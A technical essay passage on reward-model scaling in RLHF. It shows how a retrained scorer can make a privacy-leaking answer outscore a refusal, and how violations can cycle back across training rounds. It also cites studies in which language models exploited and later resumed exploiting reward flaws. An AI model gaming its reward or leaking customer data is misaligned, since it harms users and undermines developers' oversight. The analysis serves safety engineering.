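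The scores are therefore in units of annotator noise, and they change when the noise does. Sun and colleagues model an annotator who picks the better of two responses with probability $\sigma(\kappa\,\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the true difference in quality and $\kappa$ is the annotator's ability. A Bradley-Terry fit to such labels gives a score gap of $\kappa\,\Delta$. If the support company trains its annotators better and agreement on a typical pair rises from 75% to 90%, $\kappa$ doubles and so does every gap, although the quality of the responses has not changed. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that comparisons alone cannot separate reward from annotators' attention, so a wider gap may come from a better response or from a more attentive annotator.

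Training length also affects the spread of the scores. Most pairs get only one label, and a large model can often rank nearly all of its training pairs correctly. Once it does, widening the gap between the two responses' scores always reduces the loss, from 0.049 per pair at a gap of three points to 0.0025 at six. No spread is best, so the final spread depends on when the developer stops training. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) demonstrates this for ordinal labels, which grade how strongly annotators prefer a response. The scores kept growing during training unless regularisation bounded them.

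Regularisation can change between rounds. *Safe RLHF*, which trained a reward model and a penalty model in each of three rounds, adds a regularisation term to the loss, proportional to the square of each score. The term's weight was zero in the first round and 0.01 in the other two. If a pair's scores are symmetric around zero, this change lowers the gap that minimises the loss from unlimited to 3.9 points when all annotators agree, but only from 2.2 to 2.1 when 90% agree. A small change in one setting can therefore shrink the score gaps in clear-cut pairs, which may include the plainest violations, while hardly affecting those in disputed pairs.

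How easily the model can tell two responses apart also affects the spread of scores. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2026) shows that the size of the training update for a pair depends on how wrong the predicted preference is and how far apart the two responses lie in the model's internal representation. Pairs that lie close together get weak updates even when the model ranks them wrongly. On RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, reasoning pairs were closest together, since two answers may differ by only one faulty step, and safety pairs were much farther apart. Xie and colleagues measured update sizes, not final spreads. But if training stops early, one would expect smaller score gaps on reasoning than on safety, and a different pattern of gaps after a switch to a new base model, even with identical labels.

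### A wider spread weakens the KL penalty

The effect on the policy follows from the training objective. For a single prompt, the policy maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big]$$

Now define a candidate solution

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives $r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

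$$\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the divergence in the second term reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

Adding $C$ to every score multiplies each $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ by the same factor, and $Z$ absorbs it. The optimal policy does not change. Multiplying every score by $a$ is another matter, because

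$$e^{a\,r(y)/\beta}=e^{r(y)/(\beta/a)}$$

Doubling the spread of the scores has the same effect as halving $\beta$. At $\beta=0.1$, the value in *Safe RLHF*, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of a response over one that scores 0.2 points lower by $e^2$, about 7.4. If the gap is 0.4 points under the new reward model, the factor is $e^4$, about 55. A developer who keeps $\beta$ from the last round therefore loosens the restraint when the spread grows. Real training stops short of the optimum, so the difference will usually be smaller, but in the same direction.

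### A violation can start to pay without any change in ranking

Suppose the support company now uses a separate penalty model for privacy, and its reward model scores helpfulness alone. For some prompt, an answer containing another customer's address scores 1.5 points above a refusal, and the penalty for the leak is 2. The leaking answer ends up 0.5 points behind:

$$1.5-2=-0.5$$

The company retrains the reward model, and the spread doubles. Nobody touches the penalty model. Now the total is

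$$3.0-2=+1.0$$

and the policy earns more by leaking. Each scorer ranks every pair as it did before, so no accuracy test on either one would show a difference. With $\beta=0.5$, training to the optimum used to multiply the odds of the leak against the refusal by 0.37. It now multiplies them by 7.4.

The spread only had to grow by a third, not double, for the leaking answer to score as high as the other one, since $2/1.5=1.33$. A gap of 1.5 means that about 82% of annotators, judging helpfulness alone, prefer the leaking answer, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. More consistent annotators could raise the share from 82% to 88%, so improving the labels can undo a constraint.

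An experiment in *Safe RLHF*, though designed for another purpose, gives an idea of how sensitive policies are to this balance. It trained policies on the reward minus a fixed multiple of the cost, using seven multiples between 0.01 and 100. Multiples of 0.5 or less, and of 5 or more, improved one goal at the expense of the other, while 1 and 2 gave a more even result. If retraining doubles the spread of the reward model's scores, the balance shifts as if the multiple had been halved. A developer who had chosen a multiple of 1 would in effect be training at 0.5, with half the KL penalty as well.

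### Normalising the total comes too late

Many developers now train policies with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which rescales scores as it goes. It samples a group of responses to one prompt and replaces each score $r_j$ with an advantage, the number that determines how strongly training encourages that response:

$$A_j=\frac{r_j-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

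Replacing every $r_j$ with $a\,r_j+C$ doesn't change the result, because subtracting the mean removes $C$ and dividing by the standard deviation removes $a$. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) mentions that some variants skip the division, including Dr. GRPO and the method behind DeepSeek-V3.2. These variants still remove $C$ but not $a$, so a change in the spread of the scores changes the result.

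Developers usually add the reward and the penalty together and then normalise the total. Suppose a group contains two responses, the refusal and the leak. Under the old reward model, the refusal totals 0 and the leak −0.5, which gives advantages of +0.71 and −0.71. Under the new one, the refusal totals 0 and the leak +1.0, which gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. Normalising keeps the advantages the same size, but their signs swap. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves that two responses with the same weighted sum get the same advantage, however that sum divides between the parts. Rescaling the scores after they have been added therefore cannot recover the balance between reward and penalty.

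Dividing by the spread of the total can even make things worse near the break-even point. If the reward model's spread grows by 34%, the leak's total is +0.01, which is far too small to mean anything, yet in a group of two it becomes an advantage of +0.71. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) explains the general cause. Components pulling in opposite directions shrink the shared denominator, which amplifies noise. The paper also warns that the component with the largest scale dominates. *Two is better than one* (2026) measured this effect when a voting score between 0 and 1 was added to a confidence score on a different scale. The confidence score dominated the gradient by roughly a factor of ten, and accuracy suffered.

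Liu and colleagues instead normalise each component within the group before weighting and adding them, so doubling the spread of the reward model's scores has no effect. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward between −3 and 3. Over five runs, their method scored higher than GRPO on both rewards. GRPO without the division did as well as their method on correctness but failed to converge on format. These rewards came from fixed rules, so the experiment did not directly test replacing a learned scorer halfway through training.

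However, normalising each component discards the size of the differences between scores. In a group of two, a penalty gap of 5 between a leak and a refusal becomes ±0.71, and so does a gap of 0.02 between two harmless answers. A small constant in the denominator handles components that are identical across the group, such as a format reward that every response earns. But a learned penalty model almost never gives two responses exactly the same score, so in groups without any violation, its noise can count as much as a real leak does in other groups.

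Liu and colleagues also discuss a stricter arrangement, in which one reward counts only if another passes a threshold. The support company could count helpfulness only when the penalty model puts a response on the permitted side of zero, and give it 0 otherwise. Stretching the helpfulness scores would then no longer reward leaks. But the offset, harmless under the earlier arrangement, would now matter. If the new reward model happened to score polite refusals at −1, a leaking answer would score higher, at 0.

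### Retraining can stretch some scores and not others

The best published measurement suggests that real updates change the spread of scores less uniformly than assumed so far. *HPSv3++* updates a reward model for generated images with preference pairs from a newer image generator, Qwen-Image, and reports the standard deviation of scores within groups of images before and after the update. Each figure comes from 500 groups.

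| Images from | In the old model's training data? | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | No | 2.79 | 5.63 | +102% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Yes | 3.53 | 3.65 | +3.4% |

No single scaling factor would undo this. Dividing all the new scores by 2.02 would bring the Qwen-Image groups back to 2.79, but it would cut the familiar groups to 1.81, about half their value before retraining. Dividing by 1.034 would restore the familiar groups but leave the Qwen-Image groups at 5.44. A fixed penalty weight would therefore be too weak on one kind of image or too strong on the other.

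Part of the rise probably reflects an improvement in the model. A reward model gives similar scores to images it can't distinguish well, and the scores move apart as it learns to distinguish them. *HPSv3++* interprets spread as a sign of how familiar the model is with a kind of image, and the updated model judged more accurately whether Qwen-Image pictures followed their prompts. But its accuracy on their aesthetic quality barely changed, and in a further test, training the model to widen its scores on unlabelled images left accuracy flat for 3,000 steps, so spread can grow without any gain in accuracy. The update also moved the reward model to a newer base model, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the new pairs. These results are for images, and it is an open question whether a language reward model's scores would spread as unevenly. A support company that collects 100,000 new pairs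 about billing and none about privacy would have good reason to check whether its scores spread more on one topic than the other.

### When only the order matters

Sun and colleagues argue that the scale of the scores should not matter much. A reward model is meant to find good responses, so they consider it adequate if it ranks responses correctly, even if its scores differ from the true rewards. They show that an ordinary classifier trained to predict whether a response won its comparison can do this. In their experiments, the classifier usually outperformed a Bradley-Terry model unless the labels were very clean.

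They are right about best-of-N sampling, the use they tested, which means generating $N$ responses, scoring them all and keeping the top one. Only the order of the scores affects which response comes first. They evaluated all of their more than 12,000 runs this way, partly because reinforcement learning on that scale would have taken too much compute. They are fairly careful to claim that order is enough for sampling-based selection and similar settings. The argument fails when a score has to be weighed against something else.

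| Use of the scores | Adding $C(x)$ to a prompt's scores | Multiplying all scores by $a$ |
|---|---|---|
| Best of $N$ by reward alone | No effect | No effect |
| GRPO on a single reward | No effect | No effect |
| Raw reward with a KL penalty | No effect on the optimum | Divides $\beta$ by $a$ |
| Raw reward minus a fixed penalty | No effect on the optimum | Divides the penalty's weight by $a$, and $\beta$ too |
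| Fixed cutoff for accepting a response | Can change the outcome | Can change the outcome, unless the cutoff is zero |

Stretching the scale unevenly, rather than uniformly, can change which policy has the higher average score, even without a penalty. Suppose one policy always produces a response that scores 2, and another produces responses scoring 0 and 3 equally often. The first has the higher average, 2 against 1.5. If a new reward model scores the same three responses 0, 2 and 6, their ranking is unchanged, but the second policy now has the higher average, 3 against 2.

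### Putting two versions on one scale

The simplest remedy is centring, which deals with the offset. Eisenstein and colleagues add a small charge during training,

$$\eta\,\big(r(x,y_c)+r(x,y_r)\big)^2$$

which pushes the average score of each pair towards zero and so removes the freedom in $C(x)$. It puts no limit on the gap between the two responses. The squared-score charge in *Safe RLHF* does restrain the gap, as a line of algebra shows:

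$$r_c^2+r_r^2=\tfrac12(r_c+r_r)^2+\tfrac12(r_c-r_r)^2$$

The first part of the penalty centres the pair's scores on zero, and the second shrinks the gap between them. With either penalty, a score of zero means roughly "average for the training data". If the policy has improved over five rounds and the company trains the reward model on the policy's latest responses, an answer that scores zero now is better than one that scored zero in round one.

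Standardising on a fixed reference set avoids that drift. The company keeps a set of prompts and responses, runs each new version on it, and computes the mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ of the scores. It then uses $(r-m)/s$ in training and stores both constants with the version. In the leak example every gap had doubled, so standardising would restore the total of −0.5 exactly once the company had put the penalty weight on the same scale. But a single mean and standard deviation can't correct offsets that vary from prompt to prompt or an uneven stretch. If the reference set for *HPSv3++* had contained only familiar images, standardising would have removed the 3.4% and left the doubling almost unchanged.

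A third option is to fit an offset and a slope that bring the new scores as close as possible to the old ones on the reference set. Ordinary least squares gives the slope

$$b=\rho\,\frac{s_{\text{old}}}{s_{\text{new}}}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two versions. If they agree perfectly and the spread has doubled, the slope is 0.5 and the leak's gain goes back from 3.0 to 1.5. If the correlation is 0.8, the slope is 0.4 and the gain falls to 1.2, so the correction overshoots. It treats every disagreement with the old version as noise, including those where the new version is right. Fitting gaps between responses to the same prompt, instead of raw scores, at least keeps the prompt offsets out of the calculation. And no correction with a positive slope changes any ranking, so it cannot bring back a constraint that the new model has lost.

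None of these works when the stretch is uneven, so a developer might prefer to prevent it during training. *HPSv3++* deliberately widens the scores in a second training stage, but limits how much the spread changes in each group. It penalizes the model when the ratio of new to old spread leaves a set range, which is 0.85 to 1.15 for images from the start of policy training and 1.10 to 1.60 for images from the end. In a test that varied only the stage of training entered into the model, 90.5% of the ratios were between 0.8 and 1.5. This shows that developers can control spread locally, though the target here was a moderate increase.

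### Giving the penalty model a fixed zero

Comparisons alone can't hold a penalty model's zero, the border between permitted and forbidden responses, in place from one version to the next. *Safe RLHF* therefore has annotators label each response as harmful or harmless, besides saying which of the two is worse. For a pair with the more harmful response $y_+$ and the less harmful $y_-$, the cost loss is

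$$-\log\sigma\big(c(y_+)-c(y_-)\big)\;-\;\log\sigma\big(s_+\,c(y_+)\big)\;-\;\log\sigma\big(s_-\,c(y_-)\big)$$

where $s_+$ and $s_-$ are +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one. The first term is the ordinary pairwise loss. The other two amount to comparing each response with an imaginary one that lies exactly on the border and has a cost of zero. Harmful responses should "win" that comparison and harmless ones should lose it.

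Adding a constant to every cost leaves the first term unchanged but changes the other two, the sign terms. For example, if a harmful response costs 2 and a harmless one costs −2, the sign terms add up to 0.25. Raising both costs by 3 puts the harmless response at +1, on the wrong side of zero, and increases the sum to 1.32. Because training reduces this sum, it tends to move the scores back.

The border at zero can still be inaccurate. The first-round cost model put 95.6% of test responses on the correct side, the second only 84.5% and the third 85.9%. Accuracy at ranking pairs stayed between 74% and 76%, so checking it alone would not have revealed the drop. The researchers began collecting deliberately difficult prompts in the second round, which may well explain much of the drop.

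The sign terms don't fix the spread either. Doubling the costs in the example, from ±2 to ±4, lowers the loss further. This wouldn't matter if the limit on average cost were always zero, but *Safe RLHF* tightened the limit from 0 in the first round to −3 in the next two. Suppose harmful responses cost 4 and harmless ones −4. A limit of −3 then allows at most 12.5% of responses to be harmful. If the next version of the cost model doubles the spread, the same limit allows 31%. If it halves the spread, harmless responses cost −2, so even a policy that never gave a harmful response would exceed the limit.

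What *Safe RLHF* does handle well is a change in the reward model, because it does not keep the penalty's weight $\lambda$ fixed. After each step it applies

$$\log\lambda_{k+1}=\log\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C$$

where $J_C$ is a running estimate of how far the average cost exceeds the limit and $\alpha$ sets the speed. It also divides the combined training signal by $1+\lambda$, so that a larger weight does not mean larger steps. In the leak example, let the penalty of 2 be a cost gap of 2 with $\lambda=1$. When the leak's reward gain doubles to 3, violations become more common and, if that pushes the average cost over the limit, $\lambda$ rises. Once it passes 1.5, leaking no longer pays. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) uses the same rule for models that also take images.

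The correction takes time, and training rewards the leak until it is complete. If the average cost is 0.5 above the limit, $\lambda$ needs 17 updates to rise from 1 to 1.5 at the speed used in the later rounds ($\alpha=0.04$), and about 67 at the speed used in the first. The adaptive weight did better than fixed weights when GPT-4 was the judge, but that comparison covered a single round with unchanged scorers, so it did not test recovery from a change of scale. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds that the method gives no formal guarantee that the finished policy meets the limit. The method also reacts only to the average cost, so $\lambda$ can fall while rare leaks continue.

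## What happens to a policy when its reward model is replaced

A training run can carry over quantities from the old reward model, such as the adaptive penalty weight in *Safe RLHF*. A policy can therefore behave oddly just after a replacement, even if the new reward model is better in every respect. Later, its behaviour depends on what the new model rewards and which responses the policy still produces.

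### What a training run carries over

The most obvious leftovers from an old reward model are the rewards it has already assigned. Off-policy algorithms such as soft actor-critic (SAC), common in simulated robotics, store the agent's past steps and their rewards in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. If the buffer holds 100,000 steps scored by the old reward model and 10,000 scored by the new one, about 91% of a random sample will have old rewards. PPO, the usual algorithm in early RLHF, generates a batch of responses, scores it, trains on it briefly and discards it, so at most one batch has old rewards after the reward model is replaced. The same is true of GRPO and of RLOO, a related method that subtracts from each response's score the average score of the other responses to the same prompt.

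SAC and PPO also train a value function, a network that predicts future reward. SAC moves its prediction for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ towards

$$r_t+\gamma\,V(s_{t+1})$$

where $V$ is the predicted value of the next state and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. Small changes add up in such a prediction. Reward models in robotics usually learn from comparisons between clips of equal length, so adding 0.1 to every step's reward changes no comparison, just as $C(x)$ cancels within a preference pair. But with $\gamma=0.99$ it raises the correct value of every state by $0.1/(1-0.99)$, or 10 points.

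PPO uses the value function as a baseline, so a response's advantage is roughly its score minus the score the value function predicted. Suppose the support company's new reward model adds three points to every score. Two responses that should get advantages of +0.5 and −0.5 now get +3.5 and +2.5, and training encourages both. Most of this effect cancels over many samples, but PPO usually shrinks the offset as it passes it back from the end of the response, often by 5% per token (a word or part of a word). A token five places from the end receives 2.3 of the three extra points, and one fifty places from the end receives 0.2. Until the value function adjusts to the new scores, training favours tokens that end the response sooner. If the new model subtracted three points instead, training would favour longer responses.

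Some code also divides scores by a running estimate of their standard deviation. If the new model doubles the standard deviation of the scores and each batch counts for 1% of the running variance, the scaled scores are twice their usual size at first and still 35% too large after 50 batches. Finally, the optimiser, the routine that turns gradients into parameter changes, usually keeps running averages of past gradients and their squares. For a while after the switch, these averages push the parameters in the old direction and set step sizes that suit the old gradients.

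| Carried over from the old scorer | SAC | PPO | GRPO and RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored rewards | Whole replay buffer | At most one batch | At most one batch |
| Value function | Yes | Yes | None |
| Running reward statistics | If the code keeps them | If the code keeps them | Not needed, since each group supplies its own baseline |
| Optimiser averages | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Relabelling stored experience

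Early work on learning from preferences mostly avoided stored rewards by using on-policy algorithms, which need far more fresh experience. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) instead used the off-policy algorithm SAC. Each time they updated the reward model, they rescored the entire replay buffer with it before training the policy further. They also kept the preference pairs from all earlier rounds in the reward model's training set.

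Relabelling was tested separately on one task, teaching a simulated four-legged robot to walk from 1,400 preference labels, which a scripted teacher supplied by comparing true rewards. Over ten runs, relabelling improved performance significantly, and a period of free exploration before the first labels improved it further. On three locomotion tasks, the full method matched SAC trained on the true reward, while an on-policy method given at least as many labels did worse than the same on-policy algorithm trained on the true reward. But the two methods differed in several ways, so only the separate test is evidence for relabelling itself.

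Relabelling corrects the stored rewards at once, but the value function keeps its old parameters and still has to be trained on the corrected rewards. Relabelling is also of little use in ordinary GRPO training, which doesn't store old responses. It would be useful to a company that reuses old responses so it can generate fewer new ones.

PEBBLE was developed for simulated robotics, and the methods that build directly on it have mostly stayed in simulation. In *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control with Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic (2026) relabel every stored step after each reward-model update, as PEBBLE does, but they get preferences from a language model and use a simulated road junction as the task. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) alternates between updating a reward model and a SAC policy for a simulated robot arm, using labels from a model that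 processes images. *PrefMoE* (2026) trains the reward model on a fixed dataset, scores the stored experience once and then trains the policy, so the reward model is never replaced.

### Measuring how much the rewards move

A developer might want to know how unsteady a reward model is before blaming it for an unsteady policy. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, measured this for a method called REED, which also trains the reward model to predict what an action will lead to. For each stored step, they computed the variance of its predicted reward across reward-model updates. If $\hat r_k$ is the model after update $k$ and $\bar r$ is the average over all $K$ versions, the variance is

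$$v(s,a)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\hat r_k(s,a)-\bar r(s,a)\big)^2$$

On two simulated walking tasks, REED's rewards varied less than PEBBLE's when labels were few, but the difference was small with 500 labels or more. The researchers expected lower variance to give the policy a steadier target.

The policies trained with REED were usually better, but the stability of their rewards can't be the whole reason. On the four-legged walking task with 500 labels, PEBBLE reached 56% of the return of a policy trained on the true reward and REED reached 110%, although their rewards were about equally stable. Metcalf and colleagues also treat stability as a partial explanation.

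The measure also counts harmless changes. Suppose three successive versions of the support company's reward model score a refusal at 0, 2 and 4, and a leaking answer at −3, −1 and 1. Each response's score has a variance of 2.7, but the refusal always scores three points higher. For language reward models, the variance of the gap between two responses to the same prompt would be more informative, and here it is zero.

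### Forecasting the policy's response

GRPO and RLOO leave less state from the old reward model to reset, so the policy's response to the new scores matters most. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of this so far in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*. They predicted the response before training and then checked their prediction.

Their forecast follows from what a single training step does. The step multiplies the probability of each response $y$ by about $e^{\eta A(y)}$, where $A$ is its advantage and $\eta$ the step size. For a small step this is close to $1+\eta A(y)$. After rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1, the average of any feature $f$, such as length or the number of headings, changes by

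$$\eta\big(\mathbb{E}[fA]-\mathbb{E}[f]\,\mathbb{E}[A]\big)=\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(f,A)$$

Replacing the reward model therefore changes the feature's movement by $\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(f,\,r_{\text{new}}-r_{\text{old}})$. A feature becomes more common than it would have under the old reward model if the responses that have it gained more reward from the replacement than other responses to the same prompt. Computing this change requires only samples from the current policy and their scores under both reward models.

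Wang and colleagues started with six versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen policy, each already trained for 600 steps against a small reward model. They retrained that reward model in eight ways, changing the labels so that it gave more or less credit for headings and bold type, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources. They trained a ninth version, the placebo, to reproduce the old scores. They trained each policy against each of the nine reward models for 200 steps, for a total of 54 runs. Before the first run, they sampled 16 responses to each of 200 prompts from every policy, scored them and finalized their forecasts.

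With two of the edited models, responses grew until 48% and 30% of them hit the length limit, and a rule written in advance excluded those models. The other six gave 24 feature changes to predict. For 20 of these, the forecast had the same direction for all six policies, and all 20 directions were correct at the end of training. After fitting one multiplier per feature to the same runs, the forecast explained 82% of the size of the changes in headings, list markers and length. Including the two excluded models would have raised this to 83%, so excluding them did not improve the result.

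An alternative forecast, based on how far a score drops when a feature such as the headings is deleted from a response, did worse, explaining only 50%. Most of the shortfall came from length, where it explained 7% compared with the other forecast's 84%. A model that rewards headings more also gives higher scores to the long responses that contain them, and deleting only the headings doesn't capture this effect.

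They also tested real upgrades by continuing training from three of the policies, either with the old reward model or with one of three better ones: Qwen models trained on 20,000 or 80,000 pairs, or a Llama model trained on 20,000. All three upgrades raised the gold score, which is the average score from two stronger reward models and a proxy for true quality. They also narrowed the gap between the gold score and the original reward model's score, which was used as a fixed yardstick in every run. By step 200, the runs that switched to the 80,000-pair model had a gold score 0.27 standard deviations higher than the runs that didn't switch. Formatting and length also increased, as forecast.

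| Forecast or hypothesis fixed in advance | Result | Held? |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of feature changes, edited models | 20 of 20 by the end | Yes |
| Direction of feature changes, real upgrades | 7 of 7 | Yes |
| Size of feature changes, real upgrades, old multipliers | 66% explained | Yes |
| Ranking of edits by the score gap, steps 20–30 | Rank correlation 0.94 | Yes |
| Same ranking at steps 160–200, in a repeat with equal score spreads | Rank correlation −0.60 | No, it reversed |
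| Ranking of real upgrades at step 200 | Same order as forecast | Yes |
| Rise in headings within 1.5 times the forecast, real upgrades | 1.3, 1.3 and 3.5 times | Not for the Llama model |

The reversal in the fifth row also appeared in the original runs and under GRPO. An edit that looked good after 30 steps was often among the worst after 200, so a short trial run would have misled a developer choosing between these edits. The real upgrades kept their order, but there were only three of them.

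Wang and colleagues suspect that an edit's effects are harder to predict when it lowers the score of something the policy does often. After such cuts, headings fell two to three times as far as forecast. When they later compared a cut with an equal rise, the policy again moved further after the cut, though the gold score did not fall in step with the distance moved, as they had expected. At one setting of the KL penalty, the incentive to drop formatting had doubled by step 400, and with a weaker penalty it had changed sign. A new penalty on a common habit is this type of edit, so the support company should expect its effects to be harder to predict than those of a new bonus.

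The spread of a reward model's scores also mattered. RLOO does not normalise it, so a wider spread acts like a larger learning rate. Matching the spreads cut the extra response length under the three reward models with the widest scores from 134 tokens to 68, although part of that drop came from longer placebo responses. After 200 steps, the policies were still well short of the KL optimum, having moved about a quarter as far as the theory predicts for training to completion.

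The study provides little evidence about the effects of training state carried over from the old reward model, because every run began with a fresh optimiser and neither RLOO nor GRPO has a value function. It also covers only one small policy and features such as formatting, which appear in a large share of responses.

For rare violations the forecast has a blind spot. If a fraction $p$ of responses leak data, and the new reward model scores leaks $d$ points higher relative to everything else, the covariance is

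$$p(1-p)\,d$$

With $d=3$, this is 0.48 when 20% of responses leak but only 0.0003 when one in 10,000 does. At the lower rate, a sample of 3,200 responses would contain no leaks 73% of the time, and the forecast would then be zero however badly the new model had forgotten the rule. To find out how much it had forgotten, the company would have to write some leaking responses itself and score them with both models.

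### A cycle of violations

The same blind spot can affect the reward model's training data. Suppose the support company trains a fresh reward model each round using only that round's 100,000 pairs. In each round 2,000 prompts invite a leak, and the original assistant, which also serves as the reference for the KL penalty, leaks on 20% of them. With $\beta=0.5$ and training to the optimum, the odds of leaking are

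$$0.25\times e^{\Delta/0.5}$$

where 0.25 is the original assistant's odds and $\Delta$ is the leaking answer's score minus the refusal's.

In round one, about 640 pairs contain exactly one leaking response. From these, the reward model learns to score leaks three points below refusals, and the trained assistant leaks on only 0.06% of the tempting prompts. The pairs for round two come from this assistant's responses, and only two or three contain a leak, which is too few to teach the reward model to penalise leaks. The other pairs still favour detail, so suppose leaking answers now score half a point above refusals.

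| Round | Leak rate in the data | Pairs with exactly one leak | Leak's score relative to refusal | Leak rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 640 | −3 | 0.06% |
| 2 | 0.06% | 2 or 3 | +0.5 | 40% |
| 3 | 40% | 964 | −3 | 0.06% |
| 4 | 0.06% | 2 or 3 | +0.5 | 40% |

The company would see the problem disappear in every odd round and return in every even round, even though its annotators had marked every leak correctly.

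The cycle occurs only if the old pairs are absent, the assistant obeys so well that new violations hardly appear, and the new reward model loses the rule. If the company had fine-tuned the old reward model and it had kept one point of its three-point penalty for leaks, the leak rate in round two would be 3.3% instead of 40%. Leaks would return even if the new model scored them equal to refusals, because the KL penalty alone would pull the assistant back to its original 20%.

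Changing the reference policy slows the cycle. Suppose the company uses the latest assistant as the reference in each round, and the reward model keeps scoring leaks half a point higher. The odds of a leak then grow by a factor of 2.7 per round. Three rounds later, the leak rate would be 1.2%, and about 49 of the new pairs would contain a leak, perhaps enough to start teaching the reward model the rule again. Meta's reference, a running average of earlier checkpoints, should have a similar effect. The leak rate might then settle at a low level rather than swing, which would be better but still not what the company wants.

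Training can also reward a leak only after the assistant produces one. With 512 responses per training step, as in the study by Wang and colleagues, only about ten would answer a tempting prompt. At a leak rate of 0.06%, the assistant would leak about once in 160 steps, so rewarding leaks directly would do little in a short run. Leaking could return faster if training on ordinary prompts made the assistant more forthcoming in general, or if the company restarted from its original checkpoint, which already leaks.

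### Breaking the cycle

A developer can remove the first condition by keeping the old privacy pairs and the second by deliberately provoking leaks. The developer can also supply bad examples without waiting for the policy to produce them. In *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muslimani and Taylor (2024) took 50,000 steps from a robot acting at random and labelled them all with the lowest possible reward. They then used these steps to pretrain the reward model and fill the replay buffer. Learning improved significantly in 23 of 36 comparisons and never got significantly worse. But the reward model trained on these examples only at the start, so later updates could still weaken what it had learned from them.

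A store of past violations protects a detector against forgetting only if the obvious ones stay in it. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains a detector alongside a policy that looks for exploits. It stores the exploits the detector misses and, when the store is full, drops those the detector now identifies easily. Dropping them makes sense for finding new exploits but risks forgetting, since the detector may identify an example easily only because it is still training on it.

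Another option is to add separate penalties and leave them in place after the behaviour stops. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) discovers bad habits during policy training and penalises them, which gave better responses in counselling and creative writing than using the reward model alone. Retraining the reward model on the same habits did not stop the policy from exploiting it, and the reward model's test accuracy rose only from 78.48% to 78.61%. Collecting violation pairs may therefore not be enough. However, the penalty method can find only habits that already appear in the policy's responses.

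### Evidence for the cycle

The closest published evidence covers parts of the cycle rather than a language model completing it. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) trained a reward model alongside a simulated running robot, then used the finished reward model to train a new robot from scratch. When the first robot was trained for longer, it ran better but the second robot did worse. The first robot's data had come to consist mostly of good running, with few examples of good running turning into bad, and the reward model had apparently overfitted to the good running. This is the second step of the cycle, in which good behaviour produces a reward model that can't correct bad behaviour.

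A change in the policy can also affect the reward model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Hierarchical Preference Design* (2023) reports that a reward model's accuracy dropped sharply when its data switched from random behaviour to a trained policy's behaviour.

Some reward models remain reliable when used to train new policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrected faulty reward functions for simulated traffic, glucose monitoring and pandemic control, and new policies trained on the corrected versions did nearly as well as possible. Performance deteriorated only in glucose monitoring, when training ran much longer than it had during the repair. Each correction started from an existing reward function, which may have kept the corrected scores sensible where feedback was missing.

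A violation can also return for reasons unrelated to forgetting. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), a study of reward hacking, found that language models stopped exploiting a flaw in their reward and then resumed within the same training run.

The models resumed the exploit when honest solutions earned too little reward, though one of the two kept solving easier problems honestly. For both, limiting how many correct solutions counted towards each update brought the exploit back sooner. The support company can check whether the new reward model has lost the rule by using it to score old leaking answers against refusals. If refusals still score clearly higher, the reward model has kept the rule, and the company should look for the cause in the policy's training.

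## Updating the reward model while the policy is being trained

In each round, the support company collects labels, then fits the reward model, then trains the assistant against it. Some developers instead update the reward model every few steps of the policy's training, or at every step. The reward model then never falls far behind the policy, which has less time to exploit any one mistake. Each change is also small, so anything carried over from before the update, such as a stale value function, should cause less trouble than it would after a full replacement.

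Labels are the weak point of this approach. A training step may last only a few minutes, and annotators can't compare hundreds of responses in that time, so new labels usually come from the policy, the reward model or another model. The reward model learns any errors in these labels, and the policy then trains on the resulting rewards.

The danger is clearest when the reward model labels its own training pairs, because training can then reinforce its mistakes. Suppose it wrongly scores a leaking answer 0.5 points above a refusal, and training treats the higher-scoring response as the preferred one. The Bradley-Terry loss on this pair is 0.47. Widening the gap to 1.5 points lowers the loss to 0.20, so training makes the mistake bigger. It strengthens correct rankings in the same way. Because all pairs share the same parameters, what the model learns from clear-cut pairs may carry over to doubtful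 ones and correct some mistakes, but this is not guaranteed.

### Labels from a program that checks answers

In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) train on mathematics, where a program can check answers. Their reward model reads the question, a reference answer and the policy's response, and scores the response for correctness.

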